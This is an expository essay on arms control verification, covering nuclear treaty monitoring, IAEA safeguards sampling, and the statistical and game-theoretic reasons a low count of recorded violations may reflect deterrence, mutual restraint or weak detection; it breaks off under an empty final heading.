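# What Low Observed Violation Rates Show about Arms Control Verification

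## How arms control compliance is checked and recorded

Arms control agreements limit or ban particular weapons and military activities. The states that sign them usually distrust one another, so most modern agreements include a verification regime, which consists of the rules, inspections, data exchanges and intelligence that the parties use to judge whether the others are complying. Governments have operated such regimes for more than fifty years, mostly for nuclear weapons. Their experience is also relevant to artificial intelligence, where outsiders are only beginning to check whether companies follow the law and keep their commitments.

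The compliance record consists mostly of small breaches, such as late declarations, wrong numbers and disputes over inspection procedures. Ifft (2005), a former deputy director of the American inspection agency, judged in *Witness for the Prosecution* that such violations were so common that many countries, including the United States, would fail a zero-tolerance standard. Serious breaches are much rarer. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counted at most a few known attempts at serious violation under the strongest nuclear regimes.

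Three explanations could account for a low observed violation rate, which is the number of violations that someone finds and records, divided by the number of opportunities to violate. Under deterrence, parties that would otherwise cheat refrain because they expect to be caught and punished. Under mutual restraint, parties comply because they do not want the forbidden weapon, or want the other side's compliance more. Under weak detection, serious violations go unnoticed. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how violations are found and recorded, and where in that process they can be missed or left out.

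### From declaration to response

The treaty text first defines what counts as compliance. START I, the first US-Soviet treaty to cut long-range nuclear forces, had 124 agreed definitions and its successor New START had 90, according to *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014). Each party then declares what it has and where. Baker points out that even a false declaration is useful, because it commits a cheat to details. A rival would need to know about many bases to refute a national total of missiles, but a visit to a single base can expose the lie if the state has to report the number at each one.

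The next step is monitoring, which means gathering data relevant to an obligation. Under the treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, each state monitors the other itself. Under most of the large multilateral treaties, an international agency does much of the monitoring, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for nuclear material or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Ifft explains that inspectors under the bilateral treaties may record an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly to keep visits from turning into confrontations and partly because judging compliance soundly may require intelligence that no one on site has.

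Assessment, or verification in the strict sense, is the judgement of whether a state is complying, though people often use "verification" to include monitoring too. Under the US-Russian treaties, no neutral body makes this judgement; each government analyses the data and decides for itself whether the other complies. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes the result as almost always a matter of judgement, sometimes a political one. In the US government, the intelligence agencies supply the facts and the State Department leads on policy and law (U.S. Department of State, 2024). Multilateral treaties give the collective decision to a body of member states, such as the IAEA's Board of Governors or the OPCW's Executive Council. Small states without satellites or many analysts rely heavily on these bodies. The international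 agencies can also miss violations, because governments withhold intelligence to protect its sources and inspectors may visit the wrong site or reach the right one too late. Ifft therefore advises an agency to be more cautious about certifying compliance than about finding noncompliance.

After a violation comes to light, someone must still decide whether to call it one, and whether to do so in public. This step keeps many concerns out of the public record. Each US-Russian treaty has a consultative commission, such as the Standing Consultative Commission for the 1972 agreements, where the two sides raise concerns in secret. Most of these concerns are fairly technical, and the parties usually settle them with an explanation or an adjusted procedure, as Podvig and Woolf report. The START commission had issued more than 100 agreements and joint statements by 2005, so many disagreements ended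 in a procedural text with no public finding against either side.

The fullest public source is the annual report that US law requires the President to submit to Congress on compliance by the United States and other countries, as described in the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023). These reports sometimes accuse a country of a "violation", whereas international organisations generally use the term "noncompliance". Willingness to accuse has also changed over time. According to Ifft, overzealous enforcers mistook earthquakes for nuclear explosions during the Cold War, but by 2005 he saw the opposite problem, a reluctance to face inconvenient cases. The number of published violations can therefore change because accusers have become more or less willing to report them, as well as because countries' behaviour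 has changed.

The last stage is the response to a violation. In a bilateral treaty, a party can seek an explanation, press for correction or, if that fails, withdraw. Multilateral bodies can in some cases fine a member or suspend its vote, and several can refer a grave case to the UN Security Council, whose decisions bind states. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) specifies no penalties. Ifft calls the response probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes. Any claim about deterrence has to account for the response, because a state that expects discovery but no consequences has little reason not to violate a treaty.

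### Methods of monitoring

The oldest tools in the US-Soviet treaties are national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. States use satellites to count missile silos and look for secret plants, and radars to follow test flights. The treaties protect these tools by forbidding, for example, jamming a satellite or hiding mobile missiles under nets. START I also banned encrypting the data that a missile transmits in flight, with a few exceptions.

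Parties also exchange data about their weapons, which satellites can then check. Under New START the two sides had sent each other over 3,000 notifications by January 2014, and inspection teams arrived at a base with a list of what should be there. Routine inspections test such lists at declared sites, which are places that a party has reported to the verifier. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. Inspectors use mostly simple methods. They count, measure with tapes, read serial numbers and use radiation detectors to show that an object is not a warhead. At a few missile factories the United States and the Soviet Union also posted resident teams of 30, who watched the fence and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile.

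IAEA inspectors work more like auditors. Their checks, called safeguards, are meant to show that a state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. The agency bases these checks on estimates of how much material one bomb would take, such as 8 kg of plutonium, though critics consider the estimates too high. It generally inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. According to Baker, it aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive material at declared facilities.

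Random sampling helps inspectors achieve a high chance of detection without measuring every container. Suppose a state has removed a little material from one container in ten in a large store. An inspector who measures 22 containers at random, precisely enough to notice the loss, has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one with missing material, since 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90. If the state has taken material from only one container in a hundred, the same chance requires about 230 measurements. But to obtain the same amount from fewer containers, the state must take more from each, and a quick, rough check of many containers will reveal these larger losses. Inspectors therefore combine precise measurements of a few containers with rough checks of many.

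None of this arithmetic applies to undeclared sites, which are those a party has not reported. Inspectors under the US-Russian treaties visited only declared sites, and the search for secret ones was left to satellites and spies. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) describes the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement under the NPT as designed to detect undeclared activity as well as diversion, whereas Baker treats it as a system for known facilities. These descriptions differ largely because the agreement legally covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities but gives inspectors few practical ways to look for material the state has hidden.

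The Additional Protocol of 1997 expanded the IAEA's means of verification. A state that accepts it must report more of its nuclear-related activity and must allow inspectors, within limits, into places it has not reported. Inspectors may take environmental samples there by wiping surfaces to collect stray particles of nuclear material. If a state cannot give access to a location, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at nearby locations. By December 2024 the protocol was in force for 143 countries and Euratom, the European nuclear authority. But the IAEA finds suspect locations mainly through voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, and Baker knows of no process by which it could reliably find them on its own.

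Challenge inspections are short-notice visits to sites where another party suspects a violation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state may negotiate how much access inspectors get to a facility but must make every reasonable effort to show that it complies. Ifft thinks challenge inspections may be the best tool for finding and deterring hidden activity. States have rarely requested them, in part because a request looks like an accusation.

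### The main regimes

These tools came into use unevenly. The naval treaties between the world wars had no inspectors, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has none.

| Regime | Dates | What it limited | How parties monitored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interwar naval treaties | Signed 1922 and 1930; both lapsed in 1936 | Size, guns and total tonnage of warships | Notices of new ships; naval attachés and intelligence; no inspections |
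| SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Signed 1972; US left the ABM Treaty in 2002 | Long-range missile launchers; missile defences | National technical means only |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Signed 1987; US withdrew 2019 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Data exchange, inspections of declared sites, factory monitors, national technical means |
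| START I and New START | Signed 1991 and 2010; New START expired in 2026 | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | As for INF, but no factory monitors under New START |
| IAEA safeguards under the NPT | NPT in force 1970; Additional Protocol 1997 | Diversion of nuclear material to weapons by states without them | Declarations, routine inspections, cameras and seals; wider access under the protocol |
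| Nuclear test bans | 1963, 1974, 1976; comprehensive ban opened 1996, not in force | Nuclear explosions, at first by place or size | Seismic and other sensors; 337 international facilities planned, about 90% operating |
| Biological Weapons Convention | In force 1975 | Development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons | No independent verification body |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | In force 1997 | Development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons | Declarations, routine and challenge inspections by the OPCW |

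New START, the last of the US-Russian treaties in this group, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads (Defence Blog, *Russia violates nuclear pact terms*). It expired in February 2026. An American official said that month that he knew of no informal agreement to keep its limits (Libertarian Institute, *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia to Continue Compliance*, 2026).

### Technical and serious violations

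A technical violation breaches a procedure or detail but leaves the agreement's purpose intact. Examples include a missed deadline or an error by a local commander who has not mastered the rules. A serious violation defeats the agreement's purpose or gives the violator a meaningful advantage. Ifft places a third class between these two: violations with little substance that become politically important because the press or a legislature takes them up and forces a government to act.

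Treaty law distinguishes material breaches from lesser ones. Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* defines a material breach as either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow, or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's "object or purpose". In a bilateral treaty, the other party can invoke a material breach as a ground for suspending or ending the treaty, in whole or in part. In a multilateral treaty, the other parties can do so by unanimous agreement. A party that the breach specially affects can invoke it to suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any other party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, a condition that breaches of disarmament treaties can easily meet. The aggrieved party must normally give notice and wait at least three months, and if another party objects,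 they must seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means.

As worded, the second part of this test depends on which provision a party broke, not on how much it gained. A state that deployed 1,560 warheads under a cap of 1,550 would have broken the treaty's central obligation without changing the military balance. Podvig and Woolf observe that some treaties set limits so close to what the parties already planned that even a real excess would probably have had little military use.

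The designers of the US-Soviet regimes aimed to detect militarily significant violations early enough to respond, and accepted that they might miss lesser ones. Paul Nitze, who had advised President Reagan on arms control, told the Senate in 1988 that the INF Treaty gave him high but not perfect confidence of meeting this standard. Neither government used the standard as a reason to ignore the small breaches it found, so the record also includes a long list of minor violations.

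A state can also take militarily significant steps without breaking any rule. The comprehensive test ban prohibits nuclear explosions but not preparations for them, as the parties made explicit during the negotiations. A state could therefore prepare a test site, withdraw from the treaty and test soon afterwards. Ifft notes that clear evidence of the preparations would not even justify a request for an inspection.

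## Why a low count of violations has more than one explanation

A violation enters the record only if a party commits it, someone notices it and someone then decides to report it. The number of violations that an analyst should expect to find on record is therefore a product:

expected recorded violations = opportunities × attempt rate × detection probability × probability of reporting

An opportunity is an occasion on which a party could break the agreement, for example one year at one missile base. The attempt rate is the share of opportunities in which a party commits a violation, detected or not. The detection probability is the chance that someone notices a violation of a given kind if it occurs. The last factor is the chance that a detected violation reaches the public record.

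Analysts know the count and can usually estimate the number of opportunities, but they cannot see the other three factors separately. If parties violate in 1 per cent of opportunities and inspectors catch every case, the expected count is the same as if parties violate in 10 per cent and inspectors catch one case in ten. Buechel and Muehlheusser describe the same problem in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, for settings where one party monitors on behalf of another. Outsiders see only the detections, so very different levels of misbehaviour can produce the same statistics.

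### A clean record under three explanations

Suppose that a treaty has given its parties 50 opportunities for a serious violation, and that every detected violation becomes public. The numbers here are invented. Under deterrence, parties violate in only 0.5 per cent of opportunities, because inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations. Under mutual restraint, they violate just as rarely, but because they lack interest in violating, and inspectors would catch only 30 per cent of violations. Under weak detection, they violate in 10 per cent of opportunities, and inspectors catch 5 per cent of violations.

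| Explanation | Real violations expected | Detections expected | Chance of a clean record | Probability of the explanation after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 0.25 | 0.225 | 80% | 32% |
| Mutual restraint | 0.25 | 0.075 | 93% | 37% |
| Weak detection | 5 | 0.25 | 78% | 31% |

Under deterrence, the chance of a detection at each opportunity is 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0045, so the chance of a clean record, with no detections in 50 opportunities, is (1 − 0.0045)⁵⁰, or about 80 per cent. A clean record is likely under all three explanations.

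The last column comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The analyst multiplies each explanation's prior probability (its probability before the evidence) by the chance of a clean record under that explanation, then divides by the sum of all three products. With equal priors, the probability of deterrence is 0.798 / (0.798 + 0.928 + 0.778) = 0.32. No explanation moves more than four percentage points from its starting value of 33 per cent, so an analyst who began with a firm opinion would still hold it.

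The explanations differ far more in how much cheating they imply. Although the record is clean, the average number of undetected violations across all three, weighted by their revised probabilities, is about 1.6. Nearly all of that average comes from the possibility that detection is weak.

A single recorded violation would be more informative, but only about mutual restraint, whose probability would fall to about 16 per cent. Deterrence would be at 40 per cent and weak detection at 44, too close to tell apart. A longer record with no violations would do little to separate them either. It would have to cover about 1,400 opportunities before deterrence became twice as likely as weak detection. By then both would be poor explanations, because under either one such a record would have a chance of well under 1 per cent.

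These results depend on the chosen numbers. If parties violated in 10 per cent of opportunities and inspectors caught half of those violations, there would be only an 8 per cent chance of no detections in 50 opportunities. A clean record of that length is therefore good evidence against frequent cheating of a kind that inspectors can detect.

The example also leaves out false alarms. If inspectors wrongly reported a violation in 1 per cent of the opportunities in which a party complied, they would add about 0.5 false cases to the expected count, which is more than the expected number of true detections in any row of the table. When only a few violations are recorded, most of them may therefore be inspectors' errors.

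### How much cheating a clean record can exclude

An analyst who has an independent figure for the detection probability can calculate an upper bound on the attempt rate. For nuclear material at declared sites, for instance, the IAEA can work out this figure from its sampling plan. If the attempt rate is a and the detection probability is d, the chance of no detections in n independent opportunities is (1 − ad)ⁿ. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the upper bound is the attempt rate that would leave only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. Setting (1 − ad)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives n × a × d ≈ 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Hence:

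upper bound on the attempt rate ≈ 3 / (n × d)

If inspectors find no violations in n opportunities, and would detect each violation with probability d, the 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/(n × d). Statisticians call this the "rule of three" when detection is perfect. With 100 opportunities, the bound is about 3.3 per cent if the detection probability is 90 per cent. If it is 10 per cent, the same clean record is compatible with cheating in up to 30 per cent of cases. When n × d is below 3, the bound exceeds 100 per cent and the record does not rule out any violation rate.

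The formula requires the opportunities to be independent, and in arms control they often are not. A government that decides to cheat may do so at several sites for many years, so 100 site-years in one country may reflect a single decision. Detection failures can also be correlated. A detection probability of 10 per cent might mean that inspectors have a separate one-in-ten chance of catching each violation, or that there is a 90 per cent chance that the violator has a method inspectors cannot detect at all. In the second case, the chance of a clean record is at least 90 per cent however often the party cheats, so no number of clean inspections puts a bound on the violation rate. Repeated inspections help when the chances are independent, so a violation that lasts ten years, with a 10 per cent chance of discovery each year, has a 65 per cent chance of being discovered.

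Violators also influence the detection probability. Heyes (1994) points to extensive anecdotal evidence that firms make their activities harder for environmental inspectors to examine. If the parties most inclined to cheat are also the best at hiding it, an average detection probability is misleading. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 50 opportunities to cheat. Half belong to parties that never cheat and whose violations would be detected 90 per cent of the time. The other half belong to parties that cheat 10 per cent of the time and whose violations are detected 5 per cent of the time. Multiplying the average attempt rate by the average detection probability gives 1.2 expected detections across the 50 opportunities, but the true figure is 0.125. An analyst who used the averages would therefore treat a clean record as much stronger evidence of compliance than it is.

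### When cheating does not pay

Deterrence can account for a low attempt rate only if a potential violator expects to lose by cheating. Let b be the gain from an undetected violation and p the penalty for a detected one, with compliance worth zero. A violator then expects (1 − d) × b − d × p. This is negative when

d > b / (b + p)

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the detection probability needed to deter a state from violating an arms control agreement. If the penalty equals the gain from violating, the probability must be above 50 per cent. If the penalty is nine times the gain, anything above 10 per cent is enough, and if the gain is nine times the penalty, the probability must be above 90 per cent. A regime that would detect only a small share of violations can therefore deter a state that has little to gain or much to lose, while one that would detect most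 violations may fail to deter a state that wants the weapon badly.

Mutual restraint is the case in which b, the gain from a violation, is zero or negative, so the condition holds even with almost no monitoring. When the gain is small, no sharp line divides the two explanations. Even someone who knew the attempt rate and the detection probability exactly could not tell the explanations apart, because they differ in what the party would do if monitoring stopped.

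Several features of real treaties make the condition harder to meet. Deterrence depends on how likely the violator's leaders think they are to be both caught and punished. A 90 per cent chance of detection, followed by a one-in-three chance that anyone acts on it, deters only as much as a 30 per cent chance of punishment. A state that has already built the forbidden weapon may also keep its advantage after discovery. Cheating then leaves the state worse off only if d exceeds b / p, which is impossible when the penalty p is no larger than the gain b. False alarms weaken deterrence too, because a state that may be punished even when it complies has less reason to comply. In Avenhaus's model, the expected loss from a false accusation raises the detection probability that inspectors need.

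### The inspection game

The deterrence condition treats the detection probability as fixed. In practice, inspectors choose how hard to look, and their choice depends on how much cheating they expect. Game theorists call this an inspection game. According to Avenhaus, the first serious attempts to model such games date from the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of arms control inspections. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later applications to arms control, auditing and environmental surveillance.

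Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, illustrates the simplest version with drivers and police. When the police enforce the speed limit, drivers obey it, so the police stop spending money on enforcement. Drivers then speed again, and the police return. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so in equilibrium drivers speed some of the time and the police enforce the limit some of the time, each at a frequency that leaves the other side nothing to gain by changing its behaviour. Tsebelis calls the error of treating such an opponent like the weather, as though the chance of meeting a patrol were independent of how people drive, the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy".

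Suppose that an inspection costs the inspector k, exposes any violation under way, and then saves the inspector a larger loss, L. If violations occur with frequency v, an inspection saves v × L on average. The inspector would always inspect if this exceeded k and never inspect if it fell short, so in equilibrium v = k / L. The violator is indifferent between violating and complying when the frequency of inspection equals b / (b + p), the same threshold as before. The violator's penalty therefore affects how often the inspector inspects but not how often violations occur.

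Suppose, as an invented example, that a missed violation is 20 times as bad for the inspector as having to carry out an inspection, so that violations occur in 5 per cent of opportunities. If the penalty is four times the gain from cheating, the inspector inspects 20 per cent of the time and records violations in 1 per cent of opportunities. If the penalty rises to nine times the gain, inspections fall to 10 per cent and recorded violations halve to 0.5 per cent, although the parties cheat as often as before.

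Tsebelis shows that rewards for compliance, like penalties, reduce enforcement and leave the violation rate unchanged. Avenhaus obtains a related result for an arms control agreement in which the main drawback of verification is the risk of a false accusation. The violation rate is F / (F + S), where F is the inspector's expected loss from false alarms and S is the loss the inspector can expect to avoid by checking during a violation. The formula includes neither the state's gain from violating nor its penalty for doing so.

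One of several questionable assumptions behind this result is that the inspector gains nothing from the penalty. Avenhaus gives a counterexample from the Munich transport system, where the inspectors collect the fines. The rate of fare dodging there should settle at the cost of a check divided by the fine, so a higher fine should reduce it. The model also implies that fines should exactly cover the cost of the checks, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suspects that habitual dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away, which would also make the recorded rate too low.

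Another assumption is that the two sides choose simultaneously. If an inspector can credibly announce a strategy and keep to it, Avenhaus finds that the state complies. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, similarly finds that when an inspector commits to a randomised schedule, the inspected party acts legally as long as inspections remain. With commitment, the penalty matters again because its size determines how much inspection is enough. This version seems closer to arms control than the contest between drivers and police, because treaties fix inspection quotas in advance and inspectors cannot relax as freely as a police force can. Governments can still move their satellites and analysts to other work, though. However, Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, presents a variant in which the inspector moves first and stronger incentives to enforce the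 law lead to more violations.

Evidence from ordinary crime also counts against the strict form of the result. The survey *Economics of Criminal Behaviour* reports that most empirical studies find a deterrent effect from the probability of punishment and, to a lesser degree, from its severity. Tsebelis accepts that higher penalties may reduce violations in the short run, before the police adjust, but argues that the same equilibrium emerges even if both sides copy whatever has recently worked best. Such gradual learning is plausible among thousands of drivers, but less so under an arms control treaty, which may have two parties and a few dozen inspections a year. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, models a single lasting inspector who faces a population of short-lived offenders, whereas in arms control the inspected states last as long as the inspectors.

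The game also assumes that a party would cheat if nobody inspected, so it cannot show whether a particular state wants to cheat. Officials and political scientists have often criticised analysts for suspecting states that have ratified an agreement. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without studying what that state would gain from cheating.

### Separating offending from detection in other fields

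Tax authorities and financial regulators also see only the violations that someone catches. Economists estimate the rest by finding cases in which detection varies for reasons unrelated to the violator's conduct.

A case with no recorded violation may involve either a compliant party or an undetected violator. Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*, allows for both by estimating two equations together. One gives the probability that a party violates, based on its own characteristics. The other gives the probability that an inspector detects a violation if there is one, based on factors such as who carries out the inspection. Feinstein's publications include studies of federal tax noncompliance and of violations and inspections at US nuclear power plants.

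Suppose two tax examiners receive similar files at random, and one records violations in 6 per cent of files and the other in 3 per cent. Because the files are similar, the second examiner must be finding half as many violations as the first. The true violation rate is 6 per cent if the first examiner misses nothing and 12 per cent if she misses half. Comparing inspectors therefore measures only their relative detection rates, and estimating the true violation rate requires a further assumption about how many violations one of them misses.

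Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, applied this reasoning to a natural experiment. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest American audit firms, collapsed after the scandal at its client Enron in late 2001. About a fifth of large listed companies had used Andersen, and they had to find new auditors while journalists, investors and short sellers searched their accounts for similar fraud. Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only misconduct that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected the collapse, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred this earlier misconduct and could change only the chance of discovering it.

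If fraud was equally common among former Andersen clients and other companies, and if the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among the former Andersen clients, then the normal detection probability equals the rate of discovery among the other companies divided by the rate among former Andersen clients. For securities fraud that auditors uncovered, the estimate was 0.29. It is based on only 21 cases, which works out to 7 among the former Andersen clients (2.0 per cent) and 14 among the others (0.6 per cent). With two fewer cases among the former Andersen clients, it would have been 0.41. Corrections of published accounts, known as restatements, gave a similar estimate of 0.34 from 168 cases. Two broader measures gave higher estimates, 0.52 for enforcement releases by the Securities and Exchange Commission and 0.47 for securities lawsuits in general.

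Dyck and colleagues' preferred estimate combines the two measures of fraud that auditors are best placed to catch. It puts the detection rate at 0.33 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), so about two frauds in three normally go undetected. Observed securities fraud averaged 3.4 per cent of large companies a year. Dividing by 0.33 gives a true rate of about 10 per cent, with an interval from 7 to 14 per cent.

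The estimate could be wrong in either direction. If Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest, their high rate of discovery would partly reflect more fraud, and the method would understate normal detection. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures of misconduct for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. They repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, and found no statistically significant difference. But the new auditors and the press probably missed some fraud, in which case normal detection would be below 0.33 and fraud more common than estimated. All the cases are alleged frauds, because the companies settled before any court ruled on intent. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), in a draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, had put detection at one quarter and fraud at one company in seven, so the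 figures depend on the choice of data and method, although the general conclusion held.

The one-in-three figure does not apply to weapons treaties. Hiding a missile factory from satellites differs from hiding a false entry from an auditor, and there are no 2,757 comparable parties to study in arms control. But the design shows that an unexpected increase in scrutiny can provide useful evidence by exposing conduct from before the increase.

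### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Deterrence, mutual restraint and weak detection lead to different expectations when monitoring, interests or access to the facts change.

| Change or test | Deterrence | Mutual restraint | Weak detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archives, defectors or new sensors reveal past conduct | Few old violations | Few old violations | Many old violations |
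| Monitoring weakens and the parties know it | Real violations increase | Little change | Little change, since detection was already unlikely |
| The forbidden weapon becomes more valuable | Little change until the gain outweighs the risk | Parties begin to violate or withdraw | Hidden violations increase |
| Verifiers plant test violations | Inspectors find most of them | Inspectors may find many or few | Inspectors find few |

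States may choose treaties that require little of them, so comparing a state's plans before and after it signed would help explain a low count of violations.

Most of these tests require evidence about real violations, and the recorded count can be a poor substitute. Suppose weaker monitoring cuts the probability of detecting a violation from 90 to 20 per cent, and parties respond by cheating in 2 per cent of opportunities instead of 0.5 per cent. Expected detections over 50 opportunities would fall slightly, from 0.225 to 0.2, even though violations had quadrupled. When monitoring improves, the count may rise because inspectors are finding old violations or because parties are committing new ones, so the analyst needs to know when each violation began as well as when it was discovered.

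## The case that verification deters cheating

Supporters of verification expect few serious violations under a good regime, because states do not try to cheat when they think they will be caught. Baker adds that a weak regime gives states a further reason to cheat, because each may want to violate first in case the other side is already doing so. His argument assumes that both sides would be tempted to cheat without good verification, and that states can recognise a weak regime. He thinks they probably can, because experts study the important regimes closely.

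The IAEA has made deterrence an official aim. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, quote its objective as the timely detection of diversion and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". According to an IAEA information booklet, inspections also reduce distrust between states, which could lead a state to consider acquiring nuclear weapons if it persisted. Verification may therefore prevent violations by reducing the motive for them as well as by making them riskier.

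### The record of the nuclear agreements

Baker's review of nuclear verification is the most direct evidence for this view. It covers nonproliferation agreements, treaties between Washington and Moscow, and test bans. In each group, he finds that the strongest system in wide use has had no known major failure, and that monitors detected the few known attempts at serious violation. Weaker systems did miss serious violations.

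| Family of agreements | Strongest system in wide use | Known or alleged serious attempts under it | Record of weaker or earlier systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons | IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol | Undeclared nuclear activities in Iran | Standard safeguards repeatedly missed secret facilities |
| US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties | INF, START I and New START inspections, with national technical means | One Russian missile that the United States said broke the INF Treaty | Several accusations, but none of massive cheating under a ratified treaty |
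| Nuclear test bans | The international network of sensors | None | A possible test in 1979, known as the Vela incident, on which the evidence is mixed |

Baker calls the US-Russian systems "untested" against the gravest violation, keeping far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed. He knows of no widely accepted claim that either side tried. The Additional Protocol is nearly untested too, because no state is known to have built or run a secret plant for producing nuclear material while the protocol applied to it. Baker treats the lack of known attempts as some evidence that governments thought the systems were reliable. This is a weaker claim than saying the systems would have caught a determined cheat.

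He also accepts that the public would not know about a well-kept secret, though he doubts that there are many. States usually want nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige, and both require other states to know about the weapons. Of the ten states that most experts believe have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it. New leaders or changed interests have also led governments to reveal old programmes, to varying degrees, in Brazil, Libya and Yugoslavia. This reasoning works better for a first bomb than for other violations. A state that secretly exceeded a limit on missiles would gain little prestige from the extra missiles and have good reason to stay silent.

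The record has grown unevenly since Baker wrote. The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia later suspended its participation in the treaty during its invasion of Ukraine. US-Russian arms control has had no working inspection system since the treaty expired. IAEA safeguards continue. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency concluded that the items it safeguarded in India, Israel and Pakistan remained in peaceful use that year. The agency reached a similar conclusion about selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the NPT. These findings add little to the case that verification deters cheating, because all eight countries have nuclear weapons and can make more from material outside safeguards.

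### How inspectors choose a detection probability

The argument for deterrence is easiest to examine at declared nuclear sites, where inspectors can calculate their chance of detecting a diversion. The standard safeguards agreement left its key terms undefined. In 1977 an advisory group of technical experts proposed numbers for the amount of material that matters, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection and the rate of false alarms, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

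The amount that matters is the "significant quantity", which the *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines as the approximate amount of material from which one could not rule out making a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for the material a state would lose during manufacture.

Suppose that a store holds N containers, and that a state would have to falsify d of them to obtain one significant quantity. If inspectors check n containers at random, each falsified container escapes with a probability of 1 − n/N, and all d escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Let β be the chance of missing the diversion that inspectors are willing to accept. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the sample size:

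n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

If each of 200 containers holds 1 kg of plutonium, a state must empty eight of them to obtain 8 kg. Baker reports a range of detection probabilities for the most sensitive material, with 90 per cent at the lower end. At 90 per cent, the chance of missing the diversion, β, is 0.1, and inspectors must check about 50 containers (200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/8))). The exact formula that Bevill and colleagues give for random selection puts the chance of missing all eight at 9.5 per cent. The IAEA also uses an approximation, and Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact method requires the same number of samples or up to three fewer. The required sample grows quickly as the amount in each container increases. If each container held 8 kg, a state would need to empty only one, and inspectors would have to check 180 of the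 200.

A state might instead take a little from every container. Under IAEA procedure, inspectors flag a container if its measured content is more than three standard deviations below the declared amount. Suppose a quick measurement has a standard deviation of 5 per cent, so it flags shortfalls of more than 15 per cent. Removing 40 g from each of the 200 containers would leave each only 4 per cent short. Fifty quick checks would detect this diversion about 42 per cent of the time. Two additional measurements with a standard deviation of 1 per cent would raise the probability of detection to about 99 per cent. The IAEA assumes that a state will choose the pattern of diversion that is hardest to detect, and reports the probability of detecting that pattern.

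The agency sometimes accepts a detection chance below 90 per cent. Its glossary gives the example of checking fresh reactor fuel with a 50 per cent chance of finding a large discrepancy. A state may also spread a diversion across several kinds of material. Bevill and colleagues modelled an invented but realistic large uranium enrichment plant. The state's best strategy was to take about a fifth of a significant quantity from the depleted uranium and the rest from the enriched uranium, which gave inspectors only an 11.2 per cent chance of detecting the diversion. By the deterrence condition, that chance is enough only if the penalty is at least about eight times the gain. The state would still have to enrich the stolen uranium to weapons grade, which might expose the diversion.

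These calculations also assume that inspectors see the real contents of the store. According to the IAEA, a state might borrow material from another facility for an inspection, or replace missing fuel with dummies. The agency uses cameras and seals between visits partly to make this harder.

In a wide range of sources covering about 50 years of inspections, Baker found no known case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a declared facility under standard NPT safeguards. He did find reports that Yugoslavia and South Korea had diverted tiny amounts. If 40 states had suitable facilities and the chance of detection was 90 per cent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 8 per cent on the share of states that attempted such a diversion. This calculation counts each state as one opportunity because its decisions from year to year are not independent. Frequent diversion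 is therefore unlikely, but the figure does not show why states refrained.

### Detection in practice

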